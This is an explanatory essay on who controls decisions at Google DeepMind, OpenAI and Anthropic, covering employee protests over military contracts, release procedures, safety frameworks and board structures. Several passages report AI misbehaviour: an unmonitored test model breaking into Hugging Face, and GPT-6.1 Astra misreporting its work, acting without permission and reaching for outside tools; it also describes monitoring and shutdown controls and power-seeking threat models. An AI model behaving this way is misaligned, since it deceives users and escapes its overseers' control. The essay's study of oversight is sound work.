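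Employees wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. Roughly 4,000 people signed the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

Bloomberg reported that month that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a way of physically separating a customer's computers from all others, which Google needed to bid for sensitive government work, and that their managers had postponed it. These engineers withheld a specific piece of work that the company needed, whereas most of the people who signed the letter did not work on Maven and could only give their opinion of it.

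A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles. They ruled out some applications, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but allowed military work such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also admitted that it lacked some required security certifications, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

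Staff won only a limited victory over Maven, because Google worked on the project until its contract expired and the Pentagon then continued it with other companies. But the episode affected Google's reputation in Washington for years. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of a contract under pressure from its staff.

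### How Google withdrew its pledge

Employees won another quick victory in 2019, when Google dissolved an outside council it had appointed to advise it on AI ethics, little more than a week after announcing it. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Dissolving the council also removed a body that might have reviewed later contracts.

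Google then became much less tolerant of protest. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees who opposed the contract occupied offices in New York and California, including that of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. The police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed about 50 people over the following days. The organisers said that some of those dismissed had not joined the occupations. Google said that all of those dismissed had taken part in disrupting work, and Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

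The next month, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using its technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. Time magazine described the letter that August. Google replied that it complied with its AI Principles. Four employees told Time that they had received no meaningful answer.

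On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from those principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and his colleague James Manyika argued in the announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security. Under the new text, Google would go ahead if it judged that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

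Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, objects to this change in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. A promise to weigh benefits against harms gives employees nothing to hold the company to, because whoever does the weighing can always say that the benefits are greater. The old pledge also had a weakness, because Google had written it and could delete it without asking anyone.

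### An ethics board and a seat at the table

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never published a list of the board's members. Elon Musk, who hosted one of the board's meetings at SpaceX, came away thinking the board was worthless, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him.

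The founders then spent years seeking legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had asked for a structure like a non-profit's, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks that year. By then Google had owned DeepMind for seven years and paid for its researchers and chips, so the founders had little bargaining power left. They might have obtained more in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

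Hassabis concluded that an independent board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that he could do more good through mutual trust and a part in the decisions. Turner replies that an executive with a part in the decisions faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, since he owns shares and has friends among the people he would have to oppose. The events at OpenAI in 2023 are some evidence for Hassabis's view, because its directors were independent and had the legal right to decide, yet gave way within days. But the outcome at Google does not support relying on trust, because Hassabis was an executive there when the company withdrew the weapons pledge, and he helped to write the announcement.

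Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. According to descriptions it published up to 2025, its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice-president, Helen King, chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council that checked projects against the AI Principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from highly capable systems. The descriptions list the councils' leaders but not all their members, and the reorganisation of August 2026 may have changed who leads them. Such councils can stop projects. Google reportedly gave up a bid for a military drone contract in 2026 after an ethics review. But the councils' leaders are executives whom Google can dismiss, and employees do not elect them.

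### Four appeals in two months

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and defence contractors to stop using its products. Google employees expected their company to receive the same demand.

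Turner and some friends wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. They asked him to do all he could to stop any deal that crossed "these basic red lines" (Firstpost, *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*). The press first reported more than 100 signatures, and Turner puts the final number at about 250. He found signatories partly by noting who had added a heart to his messages in DeepMind's discussion channel, because he understood that Google disapproved of people organising there directly.

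More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees also signed a joint letter, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. They argued that the government was playing the companies off against each other, and asked their employers to jointly refuse any terms that could allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. This was sensible, because a company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival without changing what the military can do. But the signatories could not commit either company, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. After customers and staff protested, Sam Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. In July, employees of rival companies made another joint appeal to their employers, about the pace of AI development.

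In March some of the same people signed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Only 18 signatories came from Google DeepMind, but they included Dean. The New York Times reported that the brief had added to some officials' worry that Google might back out of a contract again. A few well-known signatories therefore appear to have made the Pentagon hesitate, although Google made no public concession.

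The largest appeal came in late April, when more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google cannot see how customers use its models on classified networks, which are not connected to its own. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarises their argument as saying that Google's only safeguard would be "trust us". The appeal later reached about 1,000 signatures, but Google had already signed the deal by then. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

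Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google's contract lets the military use Gemini for any lawful purpose. The contract states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply. One added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

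| Appeal | Signatures | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | Google did not renew, and published limits |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | End military use and create an oversight body | No change |
| Letter to Dean, February 2026 | About 250 | Block any deal without limits on surveillance and weapons | Google signed in April |
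| Joint letter, February 2026 | More than 600 at two companies | Both companies refuse the Pentagon's terms | Both signed |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Google kept the contract |

Turner had also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal meant to be acceptable to the leadership. It set out contract terms and a seven-member review body, which the chief scientist would appoint. Two of the seats would go to Google Cloud, which sells to the military. The body could only advise and delay a contract by up to ten days, but if executives overruled it, all AI employees would be informed in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, and he had received no evaluation by the time Google signed. Hassabis had the formal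 authority to demand an answer within a week, but he left the matter to busy people with no deadline, which in effect let them decide it by doing nothing.

### What a union could add

Employees at DeepMind's London headquarters had meanwhile begun to unionise, seeking a right that the company could not withdraw. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of them were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. In spring 2026 the union's members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Google's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements were correct, because only existing union members had voted.

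Recognition means that an employer accepts a union to negotiate for a defined group of workers, whether or not each of them has joined. A petition is voluntary cooperation, since it represents only the people who sign and the employer may ignore it. Recognition is much closer to a collective decision, because if a majority votes yes, the union negotiates for everyone in the group, and those who voted no usually get the resulting terms in their contracts too. The majority's power over the minority is still limited, since a strike needs a separate ballot and even union members who were outvoted may go to work.

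British law also gives union members protection that the people who signed the letters lack. An employer may not dismiss someone for belonging to a union, taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, or joining a lawful official strike. The employees Google dismissed in 2024 worked in the United States, where some of them complained to the federal labour board. Even in Britain, a union could not have protected people who occupied an executive's office.

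Joining a union also exposes employees less than signing an open letter. Unite the Union promises that Google will not learn who has signed its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, and the official ballot is secret. At OpenAI, each employee could see who had signed the letter and who had not. In a secret ballot, employees don't have to wait for others to go first or risk standing out by voting no.

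In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google for voluntary recognition. Google refused but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the two sides have 20 working days, which they can extend, to reach an agreement, and that after that the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee is a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. If it is not satisfied that most of the workers are members, it can order a secret ballot, as it did in an unrelated case described in its *Recognition decision*.

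Parliament had just made such ballots easier to win. Before April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole group (Covington, *UK Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). It now needs only a majority of the votes (UK government, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*). In a group of 1,200, a union once needed at least 480 votes, but now it needs only 151 if 300 people vote. A union that won so narrowly would have the full right to negotiate but would find it hard to organise a strike.

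The talks evidently failed to settle the matter, because by 1 December 2026 about 1,200 London employees were waiting to vote (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The organisers hoped that more than half would take part. In November, Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

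Even with recognition, the unions would have trouble influencing military contracts. The law lets the committee order an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and the unions' petition asks for recognition on those subjects. Employees have asked Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. They have also asked it to set up an independent ethics body. DeepMind's lawyers argue that none of these demands is open to negotiation. They seem to be right about the compulsory route, because research ethics and the safety of AI models fall outside the three subjects. A recognised union can appoint safety representatives under British law, but their job is to prevent injuries to workers.

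An employer and a union can agree to negotiate over any subject, so Google could widen the list voluntarily. The union could offer concessions in return, such as accepting a smaller pay rise. Its most achievable demand is probably a right for individual employees to refuse work on ethical grounds, because that can be written as an ordinary term of employment. A lawful strike must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work, so a strike for a right of refusal would be much more likely to be lawful than one to make Google drop a customer.

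A right to refuse military projects would have suited the nine engineers of 2018, because the air gap was a separate project with an obvious purpose. It does less for someone who improves Gemini's reasoning, because the same model goes to schools, hospitals and the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London and a supporter of the union, resigned in October 2026 over the contracts with the US and Israel. She worked on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently, so a right to refuse military projects would not have changed her job.

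When Liguori left, she published her employment contract, which included a lifelong ban on disparaging DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, whose sources are Liguori and anonymous union supporters, the company is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff. If it does, her resignation will have achieved more on this issue than the letters did on theirs, though Google would give up very little and its military contracts would not change.

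### Why the same pressure achieved less

Google did not need the money from either Maven or the Pentagon AI contract it won in July 2025. It told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its yearly revenue, although leaked emails showed that some managers expected the contract to grow to $250 million a year. The 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 0.05% of Google's yearly revenue, which had passed $400 billion.

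Refusing had become much riskier, however. In 2018 Google lost a customer's goodwill, but by 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut off Anthropic's business with every defence contractor. A judge later called that "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but a company deciding whether to sign could not count on a court to intervene in time. Google also had a large government cloud business and was fighting antitrust cases against the Justice Department, part of the same administration. Its leaders could now point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

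Google's growth also weakened the petitions. Its parent company, Alphabet, employed about 85,000 people in early 2018 and about 190,000 by the end of 2025. Nearly 5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, but only about 0.5% signed the 2026 letter to Pichai, which would have needed about 9,000 signatures to match Maven's share. The protest Google ignored in 2026 was therefore much smaller than the one that had worked in 2018.

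Fear for their jobs is one likely reason Google employees did not protest more about military work. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position. But in July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 names asking Google for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More than four times as many people signed it as had signed over the Pentagon. Asking for job security is safer than opposing a contract, and more people have a direct interest in it, so the comparison does not rule out fear. It suggests that anxiety about work both discouraged employees from protesting about the military and gave them a more urgent cause.

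Many employees also didn't know about the negotiations. Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, Laura Nolan said, and it never clearly told staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not even heard of the letter. In 2018 employees had months to argue about a contract they knew of, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. In 2026 they could not confirm that there was a deal until Google had made it, and by then they could stop it only if Google broke its agreement with the Pentagon.

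Competitors are eager to hire DeepMind's researchers, so the labour market can't explain why the researchers failed. According to Steinhorn, the company has had no layoffs for years and worries about losing people. The researchers had the kind of leverage that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, but few of them threatened to leave. A researcher who wanted to work for a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms could go to Anthropic, but not to OpenAI or xAI.

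Turner thought that even a group of senior people would be easy to break up. Suppose ten researchers whom Google could hardly replace agree to resign unless it turns down the deal, and Pichai would give in only if he believed that at least eight of them would leave. He could offer three of them bonuses of $15 million each to stay, at a total cost of $45 million. The other seven would then have no reason to resign, because their departure would no longer change the outcome. OpenAI's staff were safe from this tactic because their letter had hundreds more signatures than it needed. Turner instead looked for one person so valuable that Google would have to listen to him alone, so he went to Dean.

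Turner had lunch with Dean in March but left without anyone to champion his proposal. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, since the contract contains no binding limits. That is plausible but far from certain, because Dean could have made the threat and still failed to secure the limits. Nolan reported that Dean left Google in August, but nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. In October the BBC reported several more resignations, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Employees who leave one at a time after a contract is signed give the company nothing to bargain over. Google might have made large concessions to keep them in March, but by October it could not win them back without breaking the contract.

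The political climate probably did the most to make refusing riskier, but it does not excuse everything Google did. Anthropic faced the same government with far less money and refused. Google's leaders had also removed their weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. That pledge was the published rule that would have made it easiest for them to refuse when the pressure came.

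## Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI publishes its procedure for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The chief executive decides, on the advice of a committee he appoints, and the board can reverse his decision. Employees therefore know in advance how the decision is supposed to be made, whereas Google's employees found out about the Pentagon deal after their company had signed it.

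### From the first tests to the board

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets rules for three model abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it.

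The people who test the model are the first to influence a release decision. They run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The warning levels for these tests are fixed in advance. The testers put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk.

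The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company, reviews both reports. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the result need not follow a vote.

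The chief executive or his designate decides whether to release a model and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee may delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

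| Who | Role in a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Test the model and report | The Safety Advisory Group, which can read the evidence differently |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive |
| Chief executive or designate | Decides | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews, and can hold up a release | The full board |

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive decides whether the safeguards meet that standard, and he also makes the final decision on changes to the framework. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than the old one, but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards. OpenAI may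 also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The advisory group may still have considerable authority, because the chief executive can't easily overrule its experts in secret. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

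### A restructured company and a more dangerous model

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation. Delaware's attorney general published the terms on which she agreed not to oppose the change. Under those terms, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI had already described this power in its own documents, and the terms made it more secure. At first, however, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

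OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The older framework deals with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the new one includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for details of how it decides on deployment, so the chief executive kept his role in those decisions.

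In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's safety framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not yet done so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and began rewriting the framework.

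During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes about 20% more compute. Monitoring is in a stronger position than the Superalignment team was, because a training run may not go ahead without it.

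On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and set out the safeguards it required. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out many of the safeguards for a Critical model only after it probably had one.

Several other changes in 2026 concerned decisions made before a release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it does what people intend, before the company could use it more widely internally (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

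OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. How fast the company can react therefore depends on who may give that instruction and how long they take to decide.

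That month OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. If the assessors can publish what they find, the directors will have a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control, which the 2023 board lacked until Sutskever's memo.

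### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put a new version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the new version was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

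Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons to the press. She added that OpenAI wanted to develop models safely, whether it kept them inside the company or released them to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Press reports say researchers who tested the model raised the concerns, but they attribute the decision only to OpenAI. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or to someone he had designated. Jain may have been that person or may have been explaining someone else's decision. OpenAI has not said publicly what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether its members agreed, or whether the board's committee stepped in.

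It is unclear which rule the model broke. Lying about finished work is not one of the three abilities in the framework, but it matters there indirectly. OpenAI needs evidence that a model as dangerous as Astra won't cause harm on its own initiative, and one kind of evidence it lists is that the model shows few signs of deception. The model may instead have failed the alignment evaluation that Lehane described, or OpenAI may have made an ordinary judgement about quality, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work.

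The safety staff may have reported the scores and left the conclusion to the executives. They may instead have argued against the release and persuaded executives who wanted to go ahead, in which case they had real authority over one of the company's most important decisions. Or the executives may have had commercial reasons to drop the model, since they expected the next ones to be more capable, and given the test results as their reason. The advisory group's written recommendation, with its date, would do much to show which of these happened.

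The shelving is still good evidence that safety tests can change what OpenAI releases, because the company gave up a model that was days or weeks from launch. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model it couldn't replace so soon.

### A worried director

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, announced on 9 September that he was joining the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these figures were his rough beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

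Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI had predicted that it might have them within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Such systems could improve their successors, which would do the same, perhaps fast enough to overcome shortages of chips and ideas. Six months might then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer. Developers also train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. Christiano thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical worry.

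He concluded that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", by slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence and working towards common standards. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

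As a director, Christiano is much harder to reassign or dismiss than the safety researchers Remmelt Ellen had in mind, and he knows enough to judge an alignment test without relying on someone's summary. But he is only one member of the committee, which has to know which reports to ask for, and staff could defy it as they defied the board in 2023. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved less than three weeks after his announcement, but no public evidence connects the two.

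### Scores for the published rules

Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders have mostly had to judge them by their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

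They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has by far the largest gap. Better tests for dangerous abilities may need new science, but a company can appoint a risk officer or order an audit immediately. Only Anthropic described a role close to an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. Three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

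These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the assessment, so a company with a different idea of good governance could object to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, takes a simpler approach and counts how many companies' policies contain each element. For example, nine companies' policies had capability thresholds. Such a count is harder to dispute but doesn't distinguish a detailed commitment from a vague one.

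The distinction has legal consequences because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that companies often do not make clear who takes the final decision or who can veto it. OpenAI's framework is clearer because it names the chief executive as the decision-maker, but naming him does not replace a check on his decisions.

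### Three reviewers and two answers

Even a committee with the power to stop a release may find it hard to state a collective view. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Lawyers had already noticed a similar problem in courts with several judges.

Suppose three reviewers have to advise on a new model. (This doesn't describe how OpenAI's advisory group works.) They agree that the company should release it only if the tests were good enough to reveal its dangers and the safeguards can contain them.

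| Reviewer | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each reviewer's are consistent. The committee recommends release if it votes separately on the tests and the safeguards and draws its conclusion from those votes, but refuses if it votes directly on release. A secretary could truthfully tell the chief executive either that the committee found both the tests and the safeguards adequate or that most of its members opposed release. Whoever chooses the question to vote on, or the result to include in the summary, can therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

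List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a method gives all members equal weight and settles each question by the same rule, using only members' judgements on that question. For connected questions like these, no such method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements, even if each member's views are consistent.

A committee therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the release, but then it has no agreed reasons for its decision. It can require unanimity on each question, which would stop the release here but give every reviewer a veto. Or it can stop treating members equally and let one of them decide, as OpenAI does by having the chair make any final decisions for the advisory group. This guarantees a consistent answer if the chair is consistent, but the group's view is then the chair's.

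With three reviewers, the conflict is fairly rare. If each independently finds the tests adequate with probability *p*, and the safeguards adequate with the same probability, it arises with probability 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)², which peaks at about 13% when *p* is two-thirds. In a large committee with the same *p*, it becomes almost certain, because about two-thirds of the members accept each part but only about four-ninths accept both.

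The voting method also affects safety. Voting directly on the release is always at least as strict as voting separately on the tests and the safeguards, because any majority that accepts both is also a majority for each. Suppose each reviewer judges each part correctly 80% of the time. If the tests are adequate but the safeguards are not, the committee wrongly approves the model about 9% of the time when it votes on the parts and about 7% when it votes on the release. If both are adequate, it approves the model 80% of the time when it votes on the parts but only 70% when it votes on the release. A company that is more worried about a disaster than about a delay should therefore vote directly on the release.

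### Careful employees, careless company

Pettit used such cases to argue that a group can have views, and bear responsibility, that its members do not. In one example, three workers who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electric shocks. They think they should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different point, so all three vote against the device, even though two of the three accept each point. Judged by the majority view on each point, the firm knows of a serious danger, has an effective and affordable remedy, and does nothing, although no worker accepts all three points.

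So responsible employees can, in principle, make up an irresponsible company. This is perhaps more likely in an AI company, because everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose the tests miss a real danger 10% of the time. Three reviewers then each independently notice 80% of the dangers the tests reveal, and any one of them can stop the release, which is more power than OpenAI's rules give the advisory group. Together the reviewers miss less than 1% of what the tests reveal, but dangerous models still get through 10.7% of the time. Adding a fourth equally careful reviewer would lower this only to 10.1%, while halving the tests' miss rate to 5% would lower it to 5.8%.

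The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a real case of this. If Pachocki's explanation is right, OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it underestimated it, and the people who ran the test could have followed all their instructions. Competition can have a similar effect across companies. Christiano wrote that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI and its rivals had expressed concern that rapid self-improvement isn't compatible with safe development, but he thought none of their companies was on track.

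The claim is a poor excuse, though. Pettit's workers could have compared their votes, noticed the contradiction and talked again. Someone at OpenAI decided which models to monitor, and someone can decide how much reviewers rely on a single set of tests. An evaluator who reports her results honestly may have done all that anyone can ask of her, but the chief executive and the directors can change the procedure, so they are also responsible for what it overlooks.

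## Anthropic: an independent trust, the chief executive and the staff

At OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the board can overrule him. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also has a trust above its board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of its directors. They can therefore replace the people who supervise Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they do not approve models.

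### A trust above the board

Anthropic, like OpenAI's main company, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The legal form allows directors to put safety before profit but does not require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

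The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to choose directors who will use this freedom well. It has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove directors. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it could choose only a small number of directors, but that number was due to rise in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust now has the right to choose a majority.

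*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders had filled two of the seven seats, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had filled one, with Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect four directors but had elected only three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. This left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie. With the votes of the other two directors on his side, Amodei could therefore have won on an ordinary question against all the trust's directors. The trustees could have ended this by filling their fourth seat, so they were giving up part of their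 formal authority by leaving it empty.

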